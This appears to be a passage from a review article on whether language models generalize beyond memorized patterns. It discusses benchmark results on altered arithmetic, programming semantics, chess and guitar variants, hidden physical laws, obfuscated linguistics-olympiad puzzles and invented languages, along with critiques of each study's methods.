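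The replication also has weaknesses. A model wrote the distractors, and they may differ from Apple's. A second audit, by Claude Opus, passed 36 percent of the statements, while GPT-5.5 passed 12 percent. Agreement between the two auditors was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Using a model as auditor may also make the remaining questions too easy. GPT-5.5 might mark as relevant the same statements that would mislead GPT-4o, and the audit would then remove the questions on which models fail. Human auditors could settle this. The test is large enough to detect a drop of 32 points, but with 117 questions it could miss a drop of a few points.

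### Alice's brother

A riddle with very small numbers gives better evidence that small changes matter. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of this problem by changing *N* and *M*, with neither number above 7, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

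An early version of GPT-4 answered one of the four correctly almost every time and another almost never, in 60 attempts at each. Neither chance nor large numbers can explain the difference. It persisted both when the prompt encouraged the model to think carefully and when it demanded only the final number.

The team also kept the riddle's first sentence but changed the question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has (*N*), how many siblings Alice has (*N* + *M*), or how many girls there are in total (*M* + 1). The last question has the same answer as the riddle and needs the same addition. Models consistently answered all of these control questions correctly. So they could read the numbers, recognize Alice as a girl and add one, but they did not reliably do so when asked how many sisters Alice's brother has.

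The riddle assumes that all the children have the same parents. To check whether this assumption caused the swings in scores, the researchers wrote another version about male and female friends, with an extra sentence to remove ambiguity, and saw similar swings. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, scored higher on average, but their scores still varied widely between versions. None of these is a current model. Four versions are enough to show that changing the numbers can cause failure, but too few to estimate how often it does.

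These changes also matter on hard problems. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, altered 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. They renamed the variables in four ways and, in a fifth version, changed the constants but kept the main steps of the solution. Their statistical test compares each problem with its altered version and counts only the pairs where the model got exactly one right. This avoids treating related questions as independent.

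OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5 percent of the original Putnam problems. It scored 52.8 percent when the variables had descriptive names, 46.8 percent when their names were random strings of characters, and 38.6 percent when the constants were changed. Both drops were significant, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell even further with new constants, by 14.9 points. Many Putnam solutions have been public for decades, so recall is a plausible cause. But o3 generated and checked the new versions, humans checked only a sample, and some of the new constants may have made the problems harder.

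### Consistency in current models

The best evidence on models from late 2026 is *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, some with pictures. One prompt is to count the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. The members of a family differ in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

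The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently across a family of prompts, the average fell to 85.8 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent, and a weaker one reached only 18.6 percent.

A fall from about 97 to 86 percent could come mostly from occasional slips on any prompt, rather than from the variations themselves. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of answering each of four prompts correctly would get all four right 88.5 percent of the time, which is close to the leading models' results. GPT-4's failures on the Alice problem, by contrast, were concentrated in particular versions. Errors in visual perception also account for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the Google test, and a model that misses the steam above a mug can give the wrong number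 even if it counts correctly. Because the researchers chose starting prompts on which failure would be surprising, the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general.

### Stored methods

Changing the names and numbers rules out a stored answer but not a stored method. "Subtract the known toys from the total" solves all 50 variants of Sophie's question, and a model could have learned that formula from many similar problems without being able to identify when it applies. Nezhurina and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on data from the Alice problem. The model went from zero to strong performance across the variations.

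A failure can be more informative than a pass, since these probes require nothing new. If a model passes controls for each step but still fails a clearly worded question with small numbers, its grasp of the concept doesn't extend even to the nearest cases. Few of the failures in *GSM-Symbolic* meet these conditions, but those on the Alice problem come close.

Questions with irrelevant statements test a little more than questions with new numbers, because the solver has to decide which facts the concept applies to. A model that uses every number in a calculation can do well on ordinary variants, but when asked to count kiwis, it will subtract the small ones even though their size doesn't affect the count. A set of such questions that people had checked for ambiguity would test understanding better than another thousand questions with only the names changed.

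Models find it harder to learn from examples how to handle additional relevant steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their questions by one or two clauses. In a question about the cost of a phone call, the first added clause cut the price further after 25 minutes, and the second gave a discount on bills over $10. After they fine-tuned the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it did slightly better on new templates with one extra clause, but worse on questions with two.

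## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A model can solve a familiar task with new names and numbers by applying a stored method. If a tester changes one of the task's rules, that method gives wrong answers and the model has to adapt it. Wu and colleagues built the best-known tests of this kind in 2023, and later studies have altered the rules of arithmetic, programming languages and physics.

### A task and the world it assumes

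Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function, *f*_*w*(*x*) = *y*, which turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of conditions *w* that they call a world. For addition, *x* is a pair of numerals, *f* is adding, and *w* includes the number base. People rarely state *w* because they assume the same one. For example, most written sums are in base 10, and Python numbers list items from zero. The usual conditions are the default world, and an altered set is a counterfactual world.

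An ordinary test uses new values of the input *x* in the same world *w*. Wu and colleagues keep the task *f* and change *w*. If the two worlds are equally hard, a model that has learned *f* in general should do about as well in both. The altered world only has to be less common than the default, so it can be one that people already know, such as a guitar with a different tuning or a programming language that counts from one, like MATLAB or R.

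The team gave each of its eleven tasks a comprehension check. For arithmetic, the team wrote 1,000 two-digit sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. In bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the base would score zero. The questions in the arithmetic check ask which number comes next, and half of them involve a carry.

The programming task uses "ThonPy", an invented language that is the same as Python except that it counts from one. The expression "qrstu"[4] gives "u" in Python, where "q" is item 0, and "t" in ThonPy, where "q" is item 1. One-line expressions like this serve as the check. In the main task, the model has to give the output of a longer program in each of 113 cases where the two languages give different results.

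In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model must judge whether an opening is legal. In ordinary chess, White can advance the king's pawn and then move the bishop from f1 to e2, the square the pawn has left. In the variant, the piece on f1 is a knight, which can't move one square diagonally. For the check, the model must say where the pieces start.

In another task, the model must give the finger positions for a chord on a retuned guitar. A player who lowers a string by two frets' worth of pitch has to press it two frets higher to get the same note. For the check, the model must name the first three notes on each string.

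### What GPT-4 scored

These are GPT-4's scores from 2023, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check under the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running programs that count from one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings with swapped pieces | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Finding guitar chords with the lowest string lowered | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100 |

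Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6 percent is close to the score expected from guessing. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2 also did worse under most of the altered rules.

GPT-4 did well on the checks, so it had not simply missed the instruction. It passed the base-9 check 90 percent of the time. If it had also carried correctly in 90 percent of columns, it would have got about 81 percent of the two-column sums right. Still, naming the next number is easier than carrying in the middle of a calculation, and a model may be able to do the first but not the second.

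A variant's rarity seems to affect accuracy more than the size of the change. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. The guitar results follow the same pattern. Guitarists often lower the bottom string from E to D, which shifts the finger positions by two frets, and GPT-4 got 25.8 percent of those chords right. Few players raise the string from E to F, which shifts the positions by only one fret, and GPT-4 got 12.5 percent of those chords right. Wu and colleagues describe this as a memorization-like effect.

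A high score under the usual rule also did not guarantee a high score under a changed one. One task gives the positions of objects in compass directions and asks for their coordinates. When the researchers turned the axes by 180 degrees, GPT-4's score fell from 98 to 9 percent, while PaLM 2's rose from 84 to 91 percent. GPT-4 passed the check on the new directions every time.

The gaps may overstate or understate how much the models rely on recall. The researchers accept that they could not always make the two worlds equally hard. For example, finding a note of a tune in an unusual key may require finding it in the usual key first. They also worry that a gap could be too small because a model can undo the change. In a logic task, they replaced words to make the premises false, but a model could change "headphones" back to "dogs". GPT-4's score fell relatively little on that task, from 98.8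 to 82.7 percent.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent, compared with 99.9 percent in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap, but the improvement suggests that the original gap came largely from GPT-4 failing to choose a suitable procedure by itself, and less from being unable to carry one out.

### Slipping back to the usual rule

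A model given an altered rule can fail by misapplying the new rule or by reverting to the old one. Reverting is closer to recall, but an accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish the two failures.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, included a redefinition task that tests whether a model reverts to a term's ordinary meaning after being given a new one. A tester might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, and a model that answers 3 has used the ordinary meaning. Wu and colleagues report that the prize's organizers, McKenzie and colleagues, found that larger models tend to fail when a task contradicts their training text because they rely on that text.

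O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, count the two failures separately. They took calculations such as 15 + 4 = 19 from GSM8K and applied one of nine rules:

- exchange the meanings of operators
- swap two digits
- reverse the digits of each number
- rotate the digits
- add a constant to the result
- negate the result
- take the remainder after dividing the result by some number
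- replace the first number with a trigonometric value
- write the result in another base

A program generates fresh questions for each test, and the team used five sets of 405. They count a wrong answer as a reversion if it matches ordinary arithmetic and as a novel error if it matches neither rule. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to infer the rule from examples. With more examples, it reverted less but made more novel errors, which suggests it had begun trying to use the new rule. When the rule was to swap or reverse digits, it still often reverted after 512 examples.

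The old and new rules give the same answer on about 20 percent of these questions. In the paper's example of swapping digits, exchanging 1s and 2s turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20, which is 233, and exchanging them again gives 133, the ordinary answer. Rotating digits also often leaves the answer unchanged, and Qwen did worse on that rule when the prompt stated it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model gave a different answer because it expected the rule to change the answer.

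Some novel errors may also come from unclear rules. A sample prompt in the paper, which swaps 1 and 7, gives 10 × 3 as 210. This calculates 70 × 3 but doesn't swap the digits in the answer, as the stated method requires, which would give 270. If the real prompts had the same inconsistency, a model could have understood the rule and still got the question wrong.

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) also separate recognizing a changed premise from reasoning within it, but their example shows how hard it can be to write a fair question. It tells the model to suppose that 6 is prime and asks whether 6 is divisible by 2. One could answer no, because 2 is the only even prime, or yes, because six objects still divide into two equal groups, so a "yes" is not clearly a mistake. Arithmetic in base 9 avoids this problem because its rules determine every answer.

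### Old symbols with new meanings

Another way to detect a model slipping back to familiar rules is to compare a symbol that has the wrong familiar meaning with one that has no familiar meaning. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with PLSemanticsBench, a set of programs in a small language similar to C. Each prompt includes formal rules for how the language works. In one altered version, familiar operators exchange meanings, so that "+" subtracts and "<" means "greater than". In the other, characters from a rarely used script replace the operators and keywords. The model has to give the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

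The researchers first tested whether models could match single rules to descriptions in plain English, and most scored close to 100 percent. The table shows, for five of the eleven models, the percentage of short programs (typically about 19 lines) that each model then ran correctly.

| Model | Usual symbols | Rare characters | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking step by step | 65 | 27 | 3 |
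| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, lost 12 points with rare characters and 91 with swapped meanings. It could usually follow the supplied rules when no old meaning competed with them, so the larger drop most likely came from reverting to the old meanings. The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. The table shows results for rules that break execution into very small steps. With a second set of rules that used larger steps, QwQ got 71 percent of the programs with swapped meanings right, but o3-mini fell from 63 to 41 percent.

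The pattern changes on long programs. The team used a program generator to write programs with a median length of almost 800 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 69 percent of them correctly with the usual symbols, 47 percent with rare characters and 39 percent with swapped meanings. Most of the drop therefore occurred with rare characters, which had no old meaning to compete with the new one. These characters roughly doubled the number of tokens, which may explain part of the drop. With the larger-step rules, the scores were 69, 49 and 26 percent, so the swapped meanings accounted for about half of the loss.

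In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) removed the need to track every variable. They asked models only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. The best three of the open models they tested scored 97 to 99 percent on short programs with the usual operators but only 71 to 81 percent with swapped ones. Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of systematically applying the rules.

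The results also fit a narrower explanation, that the strongest models may have misread the division sign and handled most of the other programs correctly. One sixth of the test programs are valid, and each of five errors, such as using a variable before declaring it, accounts for another sixth. Only one of these errors, division by zero, directly involves an operator whose meaning changes. A model that got only those programs wrong would score 83 percent, and no model scored above 81. Mistakes in the answer key for those programs would also cap scores at 83 percent, so the key is worth checking.

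### When nobody states the rule

In a harder test, the model must work out the new rule from evidence. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on their nine rules in both the easier and the harder form. In the table, "examples" are solved calculations under the new rule, and scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | 512 examples, rule not stated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
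| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |

One sentence stating the rule helped the two older models more than hundreds of examples did, while GPT-5 learned about as much from the examples as from the sentence. Even 512 examples can fit more than one rule, as the researchers acknowledge, so some answers they marked wrong may follow from a reasonable guess about the rule.

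Training did not produce a general skill at finding rules. The team fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on eight of the nine rules and tested it on the one left out. Its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the omitted rule was negating the result, but fell by 25.5 points when it was swapping digits.

Other tests hide the rule in tasks more complex than arithmetic. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) added secret rules to chess, poker, blackjack and dice games, and models had to infer them from records of play. NewtonBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does something similar with physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, each based on a known law that its designers altered while keeping the units consistent. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the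 square.

The model chooses values for the inputs, sees what the hidden law gives, and must write down the equation before its experiments run out. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) explains, an answer counts as correct if it has the right form, even if its constants are off, and another language model makes that judgement. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which ran the test with newer Gemini models, also measured how well the equation predicted results for up to 5,000 fresh inputs:

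error = √( (1/*N*) Σ [log(*ŷ* + 1) − log(*y* + 1)]² )

Here *ŷ* is the predicted value, *y* is the true value and *N* is the number of inputs. The two measures can give different results, because an equation of the wrong form may predict well over the tested range, and one of the right form may predict badly if a constant is inaccurate. The correct form is better evidence than accurate predictions that the model stopped using the familiar law.

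Frontier models still found a similar test hard in May 2026. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) put eleven of them in simulated worlds where objects move under altered laws. The models proposed several rounds of experiments, then submitted an explanation and a program that implemented the law. The strongest models passed only half of the worlds and consistently failed those where they had to uncover hidden structure.

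That could happen without the model falling back on ordinary physics, because a hidden structure would be hard to discover even for a solver with no expectations. A control world with ordinary physics would help separate these two explanations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one, a room of movable balls that behave normally, alongside 14 scenes that each change a single law.

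### Correcting a fact midway

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules the same and changed a piece of evidence during the task. It used 474 games, each with five difficulty levels, in which a model asks questions to find something hidden. In a simple example, the game picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether it is odd or greater than 2. The model succeeds if it submits the right answer before its turns run out. In the altered version, the game gives a wrong answer to the second question and corrects it on the next turn.

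| Model | Ordinary game | Irrelevant text added | One answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 70.3 | 57.6 |

The correction lowered every model's success rate more than irrelevant text did, so the extra words alone probably don't explain the drop. Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to update their reasoning when evidence changes. The scores don't show whether a model kept using the withdrawn answer, which would resemble slipping back to an old rule, or discarded good deductions along with the bad one.

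Formatting errors also complicate the results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the required format in 316 games. If that count refers to the 2,370 ordinary games, these errors account for about half of the model's failures there. A breakdown of the failures that followed a correction would show how many were failures to revise a belief rather than formatting errors.

### Where the gap has closed

On short tasks with a clearly stated rule, the best models of 2025 had nearly closed the gap between familiar and changed rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran short programs with swapped operators almost perfectly, and GPT-5 reached 96.4 percent on altered arithmetic when it had both the rule and examples. Even earlier, GPT-4o and o1-mini had solved a set of puzzles in every number base tested. None of these experiments repeats the chess, guitar or ThonPy tasks, so they don't show whether the gaps on those tasks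 have closed too.

Long programs with altered rules were still hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, but both are now old models. These programs also test whether a model can stay accurate over hundreds of steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 31 percent of them even under the usual rules. A model with access to a computer could write a small interpreter for the altered language and use it to run the program. It would then have to understand each new rule well enough to program it once, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure. The results on altered physics are more recent, and there the models have to find the rule as well as use it.

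### People under unfamiliar rules

A common reply to all these results is that people also do worse under unfamiliar rules, and few would conclude from an adult's mistakes in base 9 that the adult doesn't understand addition. Wu and colleagues accept that people may do worse when time is short, but expect them to succeed with enough time to think and check. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker manages in the moment).

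They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test people on their tasks. O'Brien and colleagues have no human scores either, partly because it is hard to set a fair time limit for someone who has to read hundreds of examples. Khouja and colleagues did test people, but they changed the spelling of linguistics puzzles and kept the rules of the task the same, so their results don't settle the question.

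People slip back into old habits even when they understand a new instruction. In the Stroop test, a person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour. People are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. A slip by a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the concept. The evidence is stronger if the model keeps slipping when it has time to work through the problem.

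By that standard, the older models did badly. Thinking step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 23.4 to 38.6 percent but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3 to 60.2 percent. In the experiment by Thimmaiah and colleagues, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score on ordinary programs from 24 to 65 percent, but the model's score on programs with swapped operators fell from 6 to 3 percent. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored between 2 percent and 98 percent on those programs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest, so extra thinking helps only some models override an old meaning. Comparing the models with people would require testing programmers on the same swapped operators, once with a time limit and once without.

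## Putting a problem in an unknown script

When a tester changes a rule, as in base 9 arithmetic, the model's knowledge of the old rule interferes with its use of the new one. Another kind of test, which researchers call obfuscation, keeps every rule and changes only the notation. The steps that solve the familiar version still solve the altered one, but the model's associations with the familiar words no longer help.

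Early versions of this approach used invented nouns. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023), Saparov and He set logic problems about made-up categories, such as "every wumpus is a yumpus, and Max is a wumpus", so that models could not reach the conclusion from facts about real animals. The models usually took valid individual steps but had trouble choosing when several valid steps were available. Those problems stated their rules, whereas the solver of a linguistics olympiad puzzle has to discover them first. *LingOly-TOO*, a benchmark by Khouja and colleagues, disguises puzzles of this second kind.

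### Rewriting a puzzle

In a typical puzzle, the solver sees phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations and must translate new ones. A model that already knows the language can do this without using the examples. The letter swaps described earlier are meant to prevent this. The researchers applied them to the puzzle and its answers, left the English unchanged and renamed the language "Language X".

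A careful swap has to preserve patterns like the one in the Turkish suffixes mentioned earlier. The ending that means "without" has four forms, each used after either of two vowels. The last column below shows one permissible swap, which keeps the consonants unchanged so that it is easier to follow.

| Last vowel | Ending | Turkish word | Rewritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | evsiz (homeless) | ovsuz |
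| o or u | -suz | tuzsuz (without salt) | tüzsüz |
| ö or ü | -süz | sütsüz (without milk) | sıtsız |
| a or ı | -sız | tatsız (tasteless) | tetsiz |

The two vowels in each pair sound alike because speakers form them in a similar way, with the tongue forward and the lips spread for *e* and *i*, and the tongue back and the lips rounded for *o* and *u*. The swap keeps each pair together, so *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*, *o* and *u* become *ö* and *ü*, and so on. Each ending still matches the vowel before it, so a solver can find the pattern by the same reasoning.

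Suppose someone exchanged only *i* and *u*. Then *e* and *u* would take -suz, while *o* and *i* would take -siz. A solver could still use the examples to list which suffix follows each vowel, but nothing about the sounds would explain the pattern, and someone who had seen only words with *e* could not predict the suffix after *i*. There are 40,320 ways to arrange eight vowels, but only 24 of them, including the original, keep the four pairs intact.

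Other puzzles need other restrictions. In a Somali puzzle, the verb ending -tay becomes -day after four consonants made far back in the mouth or throat, so those four can only be swapped with each other. The letter groups *dh* and *sh* count as single units and stay as they are, because other sounds change into them in the solution. In a puzzle about Taa, many contestants started by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box", and an arbitrary respelling would have hidden that clue.

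The benchmark has 82 problems with up to six rewritings each, for a total of 6,995 sub-questions including the originals. Khouja and colleagues gave them to 15 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, and accepted only exact answers. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, "your iguana" (with a plural "your") is "kahmanama", which is "kahma" with "mana" inserted. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana". Most of the letters are right, but the possessive has the wrong form and is in the wrong place, so scoring by matching letters would have given credit for a grammatical mistake.

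### Knowing the puzzle and knowing the language

The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the rewritten ones. GPT-5, which had the top score on the rewritten puzzles, got 0.81 at the easiest level and 0.31 at the hardest. Reasoning at length raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.30 to 0.44.

A model could lose points on a puzzle in an unknown script because it can no longer recall the puzzle's published answers or its knowledge of the language. The four models lost between 2 and 10 percentage points on the five unpublished puzzles, whose answers they could not have memorized. This suggests that they had been relying on knowledge of the languages, though five puzzles are too few to measure the loss precisely.

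Other results fit this. In the no-context control, GPT-4o got about 7 percent of the hard-to-guess questions right in the original spelling, but only 1 percent in the new one. The losses were largest for some widely spoken languages, averaging 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and 57 on an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the models tended to lose more on languages with more speakers. Khouja and colleagues suggest that when a puzzle is too hard to solve, a model that knows the language can still guess well.

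In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) looked for the same shortcut by deleting evidence and keeping the spelling. For each example in a puzzle, they counted the questions that need a word found in no other example. In a Pali puzzle, only one example contains "hoti" ("is"), and two questions need it. Of their 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example like this. They deleted the example with the highest count and told three frontier models to abstain if they lacked information. The models rarely abstained and often still answered correctly.

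Prior knowledge would explain that, but good reasoning might too. The count treats everything between two spaces as one indivisible word, so a solver may be able to rebuild a missing form from related ones. Deleting the same example from a rewritten puzzle would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model could rebuild a form in either spelling but could remember "hoti" only in the original.

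### The trial with people

Strange spelling may make a puzzle harder even for someone who never knew the language. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 172 people, all monolingual English speakers with a university degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six relatively easy puzzles, in either the original or a rewritten spelling. Scores averaged 21.7 percent with the original spelling and 16.0 percent with the rewritten one.

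Strangeness alone could account for anything from less than half of the models' loss on these six puzzles to all of it, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. In the appendix, the models' average falls from 27.8 to 15.0 percent, and the people's loss is 44 percent as large. In the main text, the average falls from 45 to 37 percent, or 8.6 points before rounding, and the people's loss is two thirds as large. The two averages probably cover different sets of models. Also in the main text, reasoning models lost only 5.8 points, about the same as people.

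The human figure is also imprecise. After adjusting for which puzzle each person got, the researchers estimated a loss of 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true loss could plausibly be from about zero to 12 points. Only half the participants beat random guessing, which left the others little room to do worse.

The results for individual puzzles give a further reason for caution. These are the changes in average score after rewriting, in percentage points, using the appendix's figures for the models:

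| Language | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Kabyle | −15.7 | −4.4 |
| Amele | −11.7 | −4.5 |
| Tariana | −7.1 | −10.0 |
| Umbrian | −7.1 | −11.3 |
| Ligurian | +1.9 | −27.8 |
| Warlpiri | +4.8 | −19.0 |

The models lost the fewest points on the puzzles where people lost the most, although both should lose points on the same puzzles if the same strangeness hurts them. With only about 14 people per version of each puzzle, this could be chance. The models also could not lose much on Amele, where they started at 7.5 percent, and people scored below the guessing rate on Ligurian in both spellings. Still, the pattern gives little support for subtracting people's 5.7-point loss from the models' loss and treating the remainder as recall.

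The trial also provides little evidence about the largest losses, because it mostly used obscure languages to stop participants from looking up translations. A handicap of 5.7 points, or even 12, could not explain a 59-point fall on a Japanese puzzle.

### Olympiad problems no model had seen

A puzzle can also be new because nobody has published it yet. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The problems covered Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo. Members of the olympiad's jury graded five of the systems by the same rubrics they use for students, without knowing which system had written which answers.

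Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal cutoff of 70.0, and would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Four medium-sized open models did much worse, scoring 20.3 combined even when the researchers took the best of their answers to each task. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.48 on *LingOly-TOO*, because the jury also gives points for explaining the rules, but they show that a model can infer an unfamiliar grammar from a page of examples about as well as the best students.

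The jury noticed that students tended to build one compact analysis of the whole problem, while models reasoned from one question to the next. On Yélî Dnye, Gemini first explained the words for objects as doubled colour terms, then switched to the correct account when answering a later question about how the colour terms are formed. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation for each question, which makes such contradictions more likely. Some students, but no models, identified -a-, a small piece of the Komnzo verb that marks the more distant past.

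A model can't have memorized an unpublished problem, but if the problem is in its usual spelling, the model can still use anything it knows about the language or its relatives. Rewriting an old problem in an unknown script removes most of that help. However, the original may have been in the training data, and a model might recognize it from the English sentences, which don't change. The strange spelling also adds difficulty of its own. The same model could therefore score high on the olympiad and still do worse when puzzles are rewritten.

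Sánchez and colleagues tested nine models on picking real words of each language from four options, to find out how much knowledge of the languages helped. GPT 5.6 Sol got 75 percent right and Claude Opus 4.8 only 52.5 percent, yet Claude did far better on the olympiad. Removing the language names and background information lowered the average score slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The exception was Yélî Dnye, where scores fell by 5.8 points. Its name is a clue, because "dnye" means "language" and one question asks about a phrase that means "English language".

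These checks suggest that prior knowledge contributed little, as expected for languages with so little text online. But they did not change the spelling, so a model could still use any words it recognized. The five unpublished puzzles in *LingOly-TOO* combine both precautions, but the models that attempted them are much older than Claude Opus 4.8. A better test would be to rewrite the 2026 olympiad problems and give them to current models before the originals enter the training data.

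### Rules for invented languages

Many invented languages borrow their words from real ones, so a model can still use prior knowledge to translate them. "All human beings" is "tote le esseres human" in Interlingua, which borrows its vocabulary, and "kot ayik" in Kotava, which does not. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 21 existing invented languages. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct translation, open-weight models averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 from languages with words made from scratch. The models had no examples to learn from, so the low scores reflect missing vocabulary more than poor reasoning. The difference between the two averages also shows how much a model can be helped by the look of a word, which letter swapping is meant to prevent.

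Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described new languages to models in plain English, with no sample sentences. They were arguing against the view that models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow which. If that view were right, models should fail when an instruction calls for text very unlike ordinary writing. The team tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 (with and without extended reasoning), none of them recent, and ran each task 50 times per model.

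In one task, the prompt listed rare letter pairs and asked for a story in a language built from them. A control prompt included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. Rare pairs made up 57 percent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the new language, compared with 0.2 percent in the control. So listing the pairs in the prompt was not enough to make the model use them.

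In a harder task, models had to translate between two invented languages. In the first, -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copied the endings would turn every past event into a future one. Models had to follow about 15 such rules at once. Every model's translations were closer to the answer key than random strings were, and those from Qwen3 with extended reasoning sometimes matched it exactly.

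Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models work through the meaning of an instruction as well as through surface patterns. The experiments support this in a limited sense. A few successes are enough to refute the claim that models never work through meaning, and that is all the team set out to show. A user who wants to know whether a model can reliably extend a concept also needs the success rate.

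Across all the tasks, the best predictor of a low score was whether models had to answer without ordinary English spelling and words. The story in rare letter pairs had a single main rule, yet models scored lower on it than on tasks that kept English and added two or three rules. A second translation task had about 17 rules and required answers in digits and punctuation, with a zero replacing each space between words. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with extended reasoning typically scored 0.65. GPT-4o, the next best, scored 0.06.

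The researchers call this ranking exploratory, partly because they scored the tasks in different ways. The scoring may make the story task look harder than it was. For example, if "qw" and "jx" are on the list of rare pairs, "qwjx" follows the rule perfectly. But it also contains "wj", so it scores only two thirds unless that pair is on the list too.

### The tokenization objection

When unfamiliar spelling lowers a model's score, the model may still understand the grammar but have trouble reading the data, because rewritten words tend to split into awkward tokens. Zimmerman and colleagues found that ranking their tasks by difficulty gave a similar order to ranking them by how finely tokenizers split sample answers. Majmudar and Filatova cite a 2025 study by Choudhary and colleagues, in which models solved olympiad puzzles better when the text marked the boundaries between the meaningful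 parts of words.

The token-splitting experiment by Khouja and colleagues, described earlier, is only weak evidence against this objection. It tested one low-scoring model, and each new way of splitting the text produced about 290 responses that the researchers could not process properly, compared with 32 under the standard method. A stronger model might have benefited from the new splits.

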